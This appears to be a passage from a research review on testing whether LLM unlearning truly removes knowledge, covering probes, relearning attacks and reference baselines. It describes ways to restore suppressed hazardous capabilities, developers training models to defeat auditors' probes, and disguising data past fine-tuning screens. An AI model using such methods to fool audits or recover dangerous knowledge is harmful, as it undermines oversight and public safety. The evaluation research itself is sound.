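When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, they tested whether linear probes could identify the correct answer to four-option WMDP questions from the model's hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. After RMU, the probes had little success at any layer.

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this test is too easy to pass, because a model only has to scramble the ranking of four tokens at one position. They instead use *generative probes*, which have to write out the answer. For each layer, they train a copy of the model's decoder to produce forget-set answers from that layer's hidden states. They feed each token the probe writes back into the model, so the layers below the probe keep processing the answer as it grows. They train the probe on 80% of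 the forget-set questions and score it on the rest.

The WMDP test used open-ended versions of the biology questions, and another model graded how much hazardous knowledge each answer revealed. On the original multiple-choice test, Zephyr-7B scored 31% after RMU and about 42% after NPO or SimNPO, so RMU looked the most thorough. But the generative probes recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the other two. They also recovered a good deal from the NPO and SimNPO models, which scored almost nothing at the output. Similarly, the unlearned models repeated almost none of MUSE's news articles word for word, but probes at several layers could continue the passages.

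The probes could have learned some of this in training. They are linear at each step, but they are large. For the one-billion-weight Llama model that Reisizadeh and colleagues used for TOFU, the probe is a copy of the decoder with about 263 million weights, and they trained it on 320 answers about twenty authors. With a random split, it would have seen about sixteen answers about each author before being tested on the other four.

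Probing a reference model in the same way would settle this, and both TOFU and MUSE supply one. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their probes with the models' own outputs and with the original model, but report no probe scores for a reference model. Their results are strong evidence that output scores miss something, but weaker evidence of how much.

### An audit in bits

A probe's score after unlearning does not show how much the unlearning removed. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, therefore compare the hidden states of the model before and after. Let $B$ be the original model's hidden state for some input, $U$ the unlearned model's hidden state for the same input, and $Y$ a label that is 1 if the input belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. *Partial information decomposition* splits what $B$ and $U$ jointly reveal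 about $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y;B,U)=I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}+I^{U}_{\text{uniq}}+I_{\cap}+I_{\text{syn}}.$$

For example, let $Y$ be the result of a coin toss. If $B$ and $U$ both record the result, that bit is redundant information, $I_\cap$. If only $B$ records it, the bit is unique to $B$. If $B$ is the result of a second toss and $U$ records whether the two tosses matched, the bit is synergistic, because neither alone gives any information about $Y$ but together they determine it.

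Goel and colleagues call the information unique to $B$ "unlearned knowledge" and the redundant information "residual knowledge". The information in each model alone is its unique part plus the redundant part, so we have three equations for four unknowns and must define one of them. They define the redundant information by training two logistic-regression probes, one on each model's final hidden layer, to predict $Y$, with a penalty for disagreeing. The redundant information is the entropy of $Y$ minus the two probes' average prediction loss.

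Goel and colleagues could still use ordinary linear probes to read forget-set membership from the hidden states after every unlearning method they tried, on both TOFU and MUSE. The decomposition gives these amounts, in bits, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
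| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | – | 0.002 | – |

The order is plausible, with gradient ascent leaving the most information and RMU the least. But the sums should be equal, because each one is the information that the original model's hidden states carry about the label, and the original model is the same in every row. They differ by up to 0.26 bits, so at least some of the estimates must be far off, and small differences between methods mean little.

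The label is also a problem, because it records which list a question is on, not what the answer is. The original model learned the forgotten and retained authors in the same way, so there is no obvious difference in its memory for a probe to detect, and the probe may have learned only which names are on the list. Unlearning can also add a mark to the hidden states. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) describes a retrained network modified by adding a fixed vector, which doesn't change the output, to the hidden state of every forgotten input. A membership probe on that network could succeed every time without revealing anything about the forgotten content. Such a mark might matter for a claim about privacy, but not for a claim that a dangerous ability was removed.

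The retrained model's score of 0.002 bits is hard to explain. That model was trained on the retained authors but not the forgotten ones, and a probe should be able to detect the difference.

Two steps in the paper's mathematics also need correcting. To link a probe's errors to information, Goel and colleagues use Fano's inequality in the form

$$\Pr(\text{error})\ge\frac{H(Y)-I(Y;Z)-\log 2}{\log 2},$$

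where $Z$ is now the hidden state and $H(Y)$ the entropy of the label. A label with two values has an entropy of at most $\log 2$, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the inequality is empty. The version that works for two values is $h(p)\ge H(Y)-I(Y;Z)$, where $p$ is the error rate and $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If the two labels are equally common and a probe is wrong 10% of the time, the hidden states must carry at least 0.53 bits about the label. Their conclusion that an accurate probe implies information is therefore right, though the printed formula does not support it.

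The other step concerns Blackwell sufficiency. One observation is sufficient for another if it can be used to simulate it. Goel and colleagues write that if unlearning succeeds, neither model's hidden states should be sufficient for the other's. Complete success is a counterexample. If $U$ carries no information about $Y$, it has the same distribution whether or not the input was in the forget set, so we can simulate it by drawing from that distribution without looking at $B$. This makes $B$ sufficient for $U$. Success does rule out the reverse, that $U$ is sufficient for $B$, provided that $B$ carried some information to begin with. If neither is sufficient for the other, $U$ carries something about the forget set that $B$ does not, such as a mark left by the unlearning.

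Goel and colleagues suggest that a residual near zero could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". But they also describe their estimate as a lower bound on the shared information, so the true amount could be large even when the estimate is near zero. A high residual is grounds for failing a model, but a low one, like RMU's 0.08 bits, may only mean that logistic regression on the final layer missed the information. The generative probes did extract hazardous biology knowledge from an RMU model.

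### What any model would encode

The main objection to probing is that a probe can succeed even after the capability has been removed, because the probe learned the answers itself or because it reads something that any competent model would encode. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to test whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, summarises the usual precautions, including a control task in which the tester trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much it can memorise. A sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a stated baseline.

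*Suppression is not Deletion* tests methods for making code models forget outdated ways of calling software libraries. After every unlearning method, linear probes could still tell outdated calls from current ones about as well as in the original model. The baseline matters here because the two kinds of call are presumably spelled differently, so probes might also separate them in a model that was never trained on the libraries. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), which studies networks that lose old tasks when they learn new ones, addresses a similar concern by supporting its probes with other evidence, including how well a network does after its output layer is reset and retrained.

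The clearest measurement of a baseline comes from image classification. Yong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used various methods to make it unlearn aeroplanes. They then froze each resulting network's hidden layers and trained a new linear output layer on all ten classes, including aeroplanes. The table gives the results for five of the methods, with aeroplane accuracy in the first two columns.

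| Network | Own output | Linear probe | Probe on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The probe recognised 45.1% of aeroplanes using a network retrained without any, whereas guessing among ten classes would give 10%. That network had learned about shapes, edges and backgrounds from the other nine classes and from earlier training on CIFAR-100, and a new output layer could use those features to recognise aeroplanes. The retrained network is therefore a better baseline than chance. SCRUB kept 41% of the original network's lead over chance, but less than 2% of its lead over the retrained network. POUR-P kept 72% even by that stricter comparison. UNSIR's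 fairly low score does not show successful removal, because the probe could hardly recognise the other classes.

SCRUB's network can get a good probe score and still differ from a retrained one. Yong and colleagues also retrained ten reference networks from different random seeds and measured how similar their hidden states were using CKA, a score that reaches 1 when two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. On aeroplanes, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while SCRUB's network averaged 0.52 against them. Yong and colleagues sensibly treat a score outside the reference range as evidence of a mismatch, but do not treat a score inside it as proof of forgetting. However, a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the network can still do anything it shouldn't.

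Part of a probe's success can come from the architecture alone. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained linear probes to distinguish text that a model had memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from a paraphrase. They tested each probe on a text it had not seen in training, and subtracted the accuracy of similar probes trained to tell two unmemorised paraphrases apart. In Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million weights, this advantage averaged 32 percentage points across the layers. In the same network with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything, it averaged 19. Training made the clearest difference in the deeper layers. In the last layer, the trained model's advantage was 24 points and the random network's was slightly negative.

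In another experiment by Rupa and Andy, a suitable baseline confirmed that a trace remained. They trained a four-layer model to complete nine prefixes with fixed secret strings, then trained it to imitate a "clean teacher", a model of the same design that had seen the prefixes but never with a fixed ending. The student's probability of giving a secret fell from 98% to below 0.003%, and it predicted other text as well as the teacher did. But at the layer where probing worked best, a probe could distinguish the nine prefixes from nine controls 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the teacher. The student had copied the teacher's behaviour but kept much of its own internal arrangement. As with the membership labels, this shows that the model still represents the prefixes distinctly, but not that it still holds the secrets.

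Some researchers who cannot afford to train a reference model have looked for substitutes. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare hidden states before and after unlearning, and take little change as a sign that the forgetting is superficial. This comparison also has the baseline problem, because a reference model may resemble the original too. On the retained classes of CIFAR-10, the original network's CKA similarity to the retrained networks was 0.916, only slightly below the 0.926 of another retrained network.

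In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compare hidden states without training a probe. They run each question through the model twice, once as written and once with the identifying details removed, and subtract one hidden state from the other. If the model knows the subject, the differences for many questions should point in roughly the same direction. In ten models with seven to fourteen billion weights, the differences were more aligned for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about TOFU's invented authors, whom no model could have known.

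Asking a model about invented authors is an easy way to simulate ignorance, but these questions cover more varied subjects than the Harry Potter questions, which all concern one fictional world. Questions about several unrelated authors might produce scattered differences even in a model that knew all of them. Training a model on the authors and then asking it the same questions would show whether the scatter comes from ignorance or from the variety of subjects.

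### Training against the probe

A developer who knows how an auditor will probe a model can train the model to pass. Reisizadeh and colleagues openly train against probes in PARS, an unlearning method that repeatedly fits generative probes to several layers and adjusts the model to make the probes fail. They present it as a way to remove information at its source, but on TOFU, a set of 64 sampled answers from the PARS model still included a leak 73.7% of the time, compared with 75.9% after plain NPO and 84.3% before unlearning.

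Rupa and Andy examine what such training does to the probe. Their method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), finds the direction along which a linear probe separates memorised texts from their paraphrases, and penalises the model for any difference between the two along that direction. They refit the probe every 25 steps because the best direction changes as the model changes.

In Pythia-70M, a new probe fitted to the last layer after this training misclassified every held-out text, scoring 0% where guessing would give 50%. An auditor looking only for a low score would record a complete success, but reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction biases scores upwards, because chance scores below 50% are also flipped above it. With seven texts, random guessing averages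 about 66% after correction, so they compare corrected scores with those from shuffled labels.

Even a perfect reversed score may overstate what remains. If PGA makes the *average* difference between memorised texts and their paraphrases vanish, the individual differences cancel out. When the tester holds one text out, the average difference for the others therefore points in the opposite direction to that text's difference. A simple probe fitted to the others will put the held-out text on the wrong side, even if the texts share no trace of memorisation. Reversing the probe's answers works for texts in this pool, but might not work for a new one.

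Probes that PGA was not trained against give better evidence that it left something behind. PGA constrains the hidden state only at the last token of each text. When Rupa and Andy averaged the hidden states over all tokens and fitted new linear probes, the corrected accuracy reached 95.5%. Only one in twenty runs with shuffled labels exceeded 92.9%. They then extended the training to these averages. At one of the middle layers, the new linear probe's score fell to 54.8%, no better than chance, but the best of several non-linear probes still scored 78.9%. An auditor should therefore keep more than one kind of probe that the developer has never seen, and use the same probes to score a reference model if there is one.

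## The case for fine-tuning and relearning

A probe can find only what a model's hidden states already contain. Further training can reveal more because it changes the model. In the toy model, training opens even the early gate, which hides the forbidden facts from a probe. The tester doesn't need to know the gate exists, since training moves every weight in whichever direction improves the answers.

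Testers can't read facts directly out of billions of weights, so further training is the strongest practical way to find out what a model still holds. People also fine-tune open-weight models, so the test closely resembles a real attack.

The training data in a fine-tuning test doesn't contain the answers, so if a model's score rises well above guessing, the answers must already have been in its weights. A relearning test trains the model on the answers themselves. Even the reference model will eventually learn them this way, so the only evidence that the unlearned model retained them is that it learns them faster than the reference model does.

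### Training on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and a model had learned that date instead. If unlearning removes the date, the unlearned weights should have the same distribution in both cases. This means the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ should be zero, where $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U$ is the unlearning method and $Y$ is the answer to the question of when the organization was founded.

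Nobody can compute that quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and split them at random into a large set $T$ and a small set $V$. The developer applies unlearning to both sets. The tester then trains the model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. If unlearning only suppressed the facts through a shared mechanism, training on $T$ should also restore the model's access to the facts in $V$.

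The experiments used Llama 3, an open model with eight billion weights, with 628 questions for training ($T$) and 157 for testing ($V$). Three of the datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained knowledge. After training on $T$, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy on $V$ that the original model reached after the same training.

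The 88% figure is a ratio of raw scores, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the model would have kept 79% of the original's lead over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there.

Two further experiments show that the test measures what it is meant to. One used randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$, compared with 25% for guessing, so learning four-fifths of the birth years hardly helps with the rest.

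Deeb and Roger checked that the relearning test can find facts known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change. The model's accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Training on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83%.

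The results were different when a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning. The recovery ratio was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, a ratio that low is about what a model that had never seen the birthdays would get, so these two methods may really have removed most of them. Models also learn TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, so a method that does well on TOFU may fail on knowledge from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one fine-tuned dataset.

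A model can also pass this test without having lost any knowledge. If each fact is hidden by a separate mechanism, training on some facts won't recover the others, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. The test doesn't suit skills either. For example, nobody knows how to split the ability to write code into parts so that training on one teaches the model nothing about the others.

### What ten unrelated samples can restore

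Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used far less training in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They started with versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU or NPO, and one that had only learned to refuse hazardous questions. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Training before the test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
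|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the retain set by definition excludes the tested knowledge. After fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. The samples restored more of the original score after RMU than after refusal training, which is not regarded as removing knowledge. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered fully.

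A simple probe detected little of the capability in the same RMU model. When Łucki and colleagues applied the decoder to the hidden states after each layer, even the best layer scored only 31.8%. But they could undo RMU without any training. Deleting one direction from the hidden states at each layer raised the score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, so RMU had largely hidden the capability in this model rather than removed it.

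A little extra training might improve any model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and checking this requires a model that never had the knowledge being tested. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained such models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. Thousands of steps of further training on Wikipedia text left these models' WMDP scores unchanged. The same training soon defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's hidden states on dangerous topics.

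### The form of the training data

If data without the answers can bring the answers back, the tester's choice of data matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on the same subject loses most of its advantage over unrelated text when every training set gets the same number of steps and the best score along the way is counted. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had favored related text, but its training sets differed in size, so a single pass over each meant different amounts of training, and recovery often peaked partway through.

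They then compared training on the same subject with training on the same sentence structure, using TOFU and a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights that had unlearned ten authors. The target questions gave details such as an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. One training set asked other questions about the same authors. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. The second set was about twice as similar to the target questions as the first (0.45 against 0.23), on a measure based on how many characters must change to turn one sentence into another.

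After all three unlearning methods, the name questions restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors did. In one comparison, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions restored forgotten names within a few steps, while the questions about the same authors restored nothing even after long training. This is striking because the questions about the same authors contain the forgotten names, which would break the rules of a fine-tuning test. One of them asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer repeats his name along with the city.

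Yoon and colleagues explain this through the gradients. In an unlearned model, training on similarly worded questions changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would. If unlearning has made the model fail on one kind of question, training on that kind of question undoes it. They also found that paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced the recovery. That may mean the method removed more of the knowledge, or only that it hid the knowledge in a way that training on a single sentence pattern doesn't reverse.

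Training data can also miss the relevant weights for a simpler reason. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is proportional to $x_j$, the value of input $j$. If that input is zero throughout the training text, the weight doesn't change. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance Is Not Enough* that a change to weights used mainly for forgotten content can therefore survive any amount of training on retained content. A tester who uses only unrelated text may be training the wrong weights. The independent-facts design is strong partly because its training questions have the same form and subject as the test questions.

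### Methods built to withstand the test

Developers have responded with methods designed to resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested an early one, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's hidden states on harmful text. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy by fine-tuning the RepNoise model as by fine-tuning the original.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, did better. They noticed that hidden states vary mostly along a few main directions, that unlearning mostly changes the model along those directions, and that fine-tuning quickly reverses the changes there. In a simplified model of training, they derive that the share of a change reversed after $t$ steps is about

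$$1-e^{-c\sigma^2t},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the hidden states along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time training has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second.

Their method, MCU, therefore leaves the main directions out of the unlearning loss. They combined it with CIR, an existing technique that removes those directions from the gradients, and with two ways of disrupting a model's internal signals, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking acts on the outputs of the feed-forward layers. They applied the independent-facts test to the cybersecurity part of WMDP, on which the original eight-billion-weight Llama model scored 57.6%.

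| Method | After unlearning | After training on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination recovered to only 31.6%, with almost no loss on MMLU. An untaught model scored a similar 31.2% on the invented birthdays, although those were different questions. But the explanation for the method is that its changes are slow to reverse, which doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. According to the formula, enough training reverses a change along any direction with some variance. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the gradients along the minor directions average out, so an attacker could never reliably rebuild them. A longer attack, also run on a reference model, would be a good way to test this.

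*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that its method, JensUn++, kept forgotten knowledge from returning when training continued on the retain set (the "benign" setting). This result is useful to developers who worry that customers will accidentally undo the unlearning. It is weaker evidence of removal, because someone trying to recover the knowledge would choose more effective data.

### Timing the return

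A relearning test can use the most effective data of all, the forget set, but only the speed of recovery counts.

Chen and colleagues measured this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's authors. Their score, extraction strength, is the share of an answer that the model can complete when given the beginning. It is near 1 if the model needs only the first word or two, and near 0 if it needs almost the whole answer. They trained each model on the forget set and the retain set together. Their own method, FRP, zeroes 3% of the weights in the feed-forward layers, choosing those that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

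| Passes over the data | Reference model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the knowledge eventually returns after every unlearning method. The last row alone isn't enough to show that, because the reference model's score also rose, and it had no removed knowledge to recover. The stronger evidence is that the unlearned models reached the same score in fewer passes. The reference model needed ten passes to reach 0.365. Interpolating between rows, FRP needed about five and a half and NPO about four and a half. RMU got there within the first pass, even though it had the lowest score in the table before any training.

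The FRP model relearned more slowly than the NPO model, but some of that slowness may come from damage to the model. Before relearning, it scored 0.405 for general usefulness, compared with 0.568 for NPO and 0.593 for the reference model. Zeroing weights in the reference model by the same rule would give a fairer comparison.

Several other 2026 papers include relearning tests. *BLADE* (2026) had the best score of eight methods when a language model judged its answers about two of TOFU's fictional authors, but the paper reports that it performs worse when training resumes on the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as a retrained model. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) has the best result of this kind. Its version of NPO, which updates whole weight matrices in a coordinated way,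 stayed close to the reference model throughout relearning. The attack used only a tenth of the forget set, so a longer one with more data might still reveal a difference between the two models.

Relearning speed can be a single number. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up how far the model still is from having relearned the forget set, over the whole of the training:

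$$\int_0^\infty\big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta^*)\big]\,dt,$$

where $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, $\theta_t$ the weights after training on that set for a time $t$, and $\theta^*$ the fully relearned weights. If the excess error starts at $e_0$ and decays at a rate $k$, the integral is $e_0/k$. So the number doubles if the model relearns half as fast, and also if it relearns at the same speed from twice the starting error. A method can therefore score well by making the model very bad at the forget set to begin with. Tran and Woo want the number as large as possible. For a claim of removal, matching the reference model's value would be a better target.

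### Models that never saw the material

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues show how a large reference model behaves under a serious attack. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining. The filtered models trained on 550 billion tokens, the same amount as an unfiltered model, and performed as well as that model outside biology.

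The attack fine-tuned the filtered models for two passes over WMDP's own collection of 24,453 hazard-related papers, about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models resisted throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, less than a tenth as many. This supports the central argument for relearning tests. If a model that has never read the material takes this long to learn it, a model that recovers the knowledge after ten samples must have had it already.

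The filter probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it should. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than necessary, including some harmless biology that would have helped the models understand the attack papers. Some missing capabilities are also quick to teach, and one model acquired one after a single step, so the tester has to measure how quickly the reference model learns the specific capability being tested.

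O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was small in absolute terms. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, and anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run many thousands. The researchers think the main obstacle may be getting good data, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

The filtered models did fail one kind of test. They answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this until the attacker also fine-tuned the model, and no tested defence withstood the passage and fine-tuning together. This weakness matters to a regulator, but it doesn't show that removal failed, because a model that never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it.

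### Slow recovery for other reasons

A model may fail to regain a capability because unlearning damaged the model as a whole. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) put eleven unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model through the same relearning attack on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points. Three others, including two based on gradient ascent, regained between 0 and 1.2 points, but they had also lost most of their general ability. Three more regained almost nothing because unlearning had hardly changed them.

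To tell these cases apart, Ataee and Triantafillou measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight (the average squared gradient) before and after unlearning. On ordinary Wikipedia text, this sensitivity changed by 11% to 15% in the three collapsed models and by 0.2% in the RMU model. Reporting the final score alongside the gain would also identify the models that never forgot anything. For example, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, then dropped slightly further under the attack. Judged by the gain alone, the noisy model was more robust than one treated with FRP.

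A collapsed model may also retain more knowledge than its scores suggest. In tests by Chen and colleagues, gradient ascent left one small TOFU model with a usefulness score of zero and an extraction strength of 0.033. One pass of training on the forget set raised its extraction strength only to 0.104. But one pass on the *retain* set, which contains nothing about the forgotten authors, restored the model's usefulness and raised its extraction strength to 0.392. The reference model stayed at 0.059 after the same training. Testers should therefore repair a damaged model before checking whether it has lost the knowledge.

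The training recipe can also cause relearning to fail. When Chen and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent on the RMU model, its extraction strength stayed at 0.035. One pass at the same learning rate with Adagrad, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, raised it to 0.597. AdamW, a standard choice for language models, raised it to 0.611 at a fifth of that rate. The difference is partly due to step size. In a model with a billion weights and a gradient of length 1, Adam moves the weights about 30,000 times as far per step as plain gradient descent at the same learning rate.

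A larger learning rate would make up for that, but some obstacles slow plain gradient descent at any usable rate. Suppose the loss curves 10,000 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The steps must be small enough for the sharp direction, so covering 90% of the distance in the flat one takes about 23,000 steps. An optimiser that adapts each weight's step size, such as Adam, can be far quicker if those directions line up with individual weights. Tran and Woo's theory assumes gradient descent on a convex loss, and its bound on the delay grows with this ratio of curvatures. A method that raises the ratio may therefore slow plain gradient descent but not Adam. The bound is also only an upper bound, so raising it doesn't guarantee any delay.

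Chen and colleagues discard settings under which no model recovers, because they don't consider these real attacks. That is sensible for comparing today's methods, but if every method had truly removed the knowledge, the same rule would discard the evidence. A better check is to run each recipe on a model known to still contain hidden knowledge, such as the one in which Deeb and Roger left the birthdays intact in the first layers. If a recipe can't recover those birthdays, its failure on another model is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

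An unlearned model can also relearn *more slowly* than the reference model. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, saw this in a small image generator that had unlearned one handwritten digit, and took it as a sign that the digit was gone. A generator that had unlearned male faces relearned them faster than the reference model, so they concluded that it still encoded the faces. That conclusion is sound, but the one about the digit is less secure, because unlearning might leave the knowledge in place and add an obstacle that this particular training is slow to remove.

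Chen and colleagues tested an RMU model whose extraction strength rose by only 0.003 after one pass over the forget set, half the reference model's gain of 0.006. One pass over the forget and retain sets together, which also took many more steps, raised it by 0.426, compared with 0.008 for the reference model. Another RMU model, trained for the same task, reached 0.420 from the forget set alone.

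## The case for matching the tests to who can reach the model

Retraining a model requires its weights or a service that will change them, and most users of a commercial language model have neither. If a developer required every model to resist retraining, some would fail because of attacks that nobody outside the company could carry out. But testing only the answers would pass some models in which anyone could restore the capability in an afternoon.

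On this view, the right adversary class depends on the model. A certificate should cover what real adversaries can do after release, with a margin in case the developer has underestimated them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) takes this approach to two open-weight models and calls for tests of "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

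### Four kinds of access

If attackers have text access only, the tester should query the whole product, including its filters and sampling limits, with as many questions and optimised prompts as an attacker could send before the provider noticed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that needs this kind of test. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so if the developer has published a smaller model of the same family, the tester should also try prompts optimised on it.

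With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples and the provider trains the model. The provider can screen the data, cap the number of steps, test the resulting model and withdraw it. The tester should therefore attack through the service, with those controls switched on. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who disguise harmful data to get past the screen or mix a little of it into harmless data. An attacker trying to reverse unlearning may not need a disguise. The ten retain-set samples that restored hazardous biology knowledge to Zephyr-7B after RMU contained nothing that a screen for hazardous biology should catch.

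Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control how others change the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes an attacker who chooses the data, the training objective, the optimiser, the learning rates and the number of updates. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds other ways to change a model, such as pruning, compressing or editing it, or merging it with others, and considers worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release. Attackers still need the model to be useful, so *A Few Steps Further* counts an attack as a failure if the model produces harmful text but has lost its fluency or general ability. Testers should therefore report general ability next to every attack score.

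Someone who steals weights can do all of this, and may also get more than the unlearned model. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes a system that drafts every answer with the *original* model. If the unlearned model gives the draft a much lower probability than the original does, the system rejects it and tries again with the rejected words blocked. On TOFU, an outsider learns about as little from the answers as from a retrained model's, but a thief would get the original model intact. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is about image retrieval, states a similar limit. Its guarantee covers only the released part of the model, while the developer keeps a second part that restores what the first has lost. To cover theft, the tester has to examine every model the developer stores, including any copy from before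 the unlearning.

### Why the claim needs a budget

An attacker with enough data and computing power can teach a dangerous subject even to the reference model. The claim that nobody can restore a capability is therefore false for every open-weight model unless the claim limits how much data and computing power the attacker may use.

Let $P$ and $Q$ again be the distributions of the unlearned and the reference model's weights, $s_a(W)$ the score that attack $a$ reaches from the weights $W$, and $c(a)$ the cost of the attack. The best expected score for a budget of $b$ is

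$$V_P(b)=\sup_{a:\,c(a)\le b}\;\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[s_a(W)],$$

and $V_Q(b)$ is the same for the reference model. The certificate then requires $V_P(b)\le V_Q(b)+\eta$ at every $b$ up to a limit $B$. It has to hold at every budget because the gap between a suppressed capability and a missing one can be invisible before any training and close again after a lot of it.

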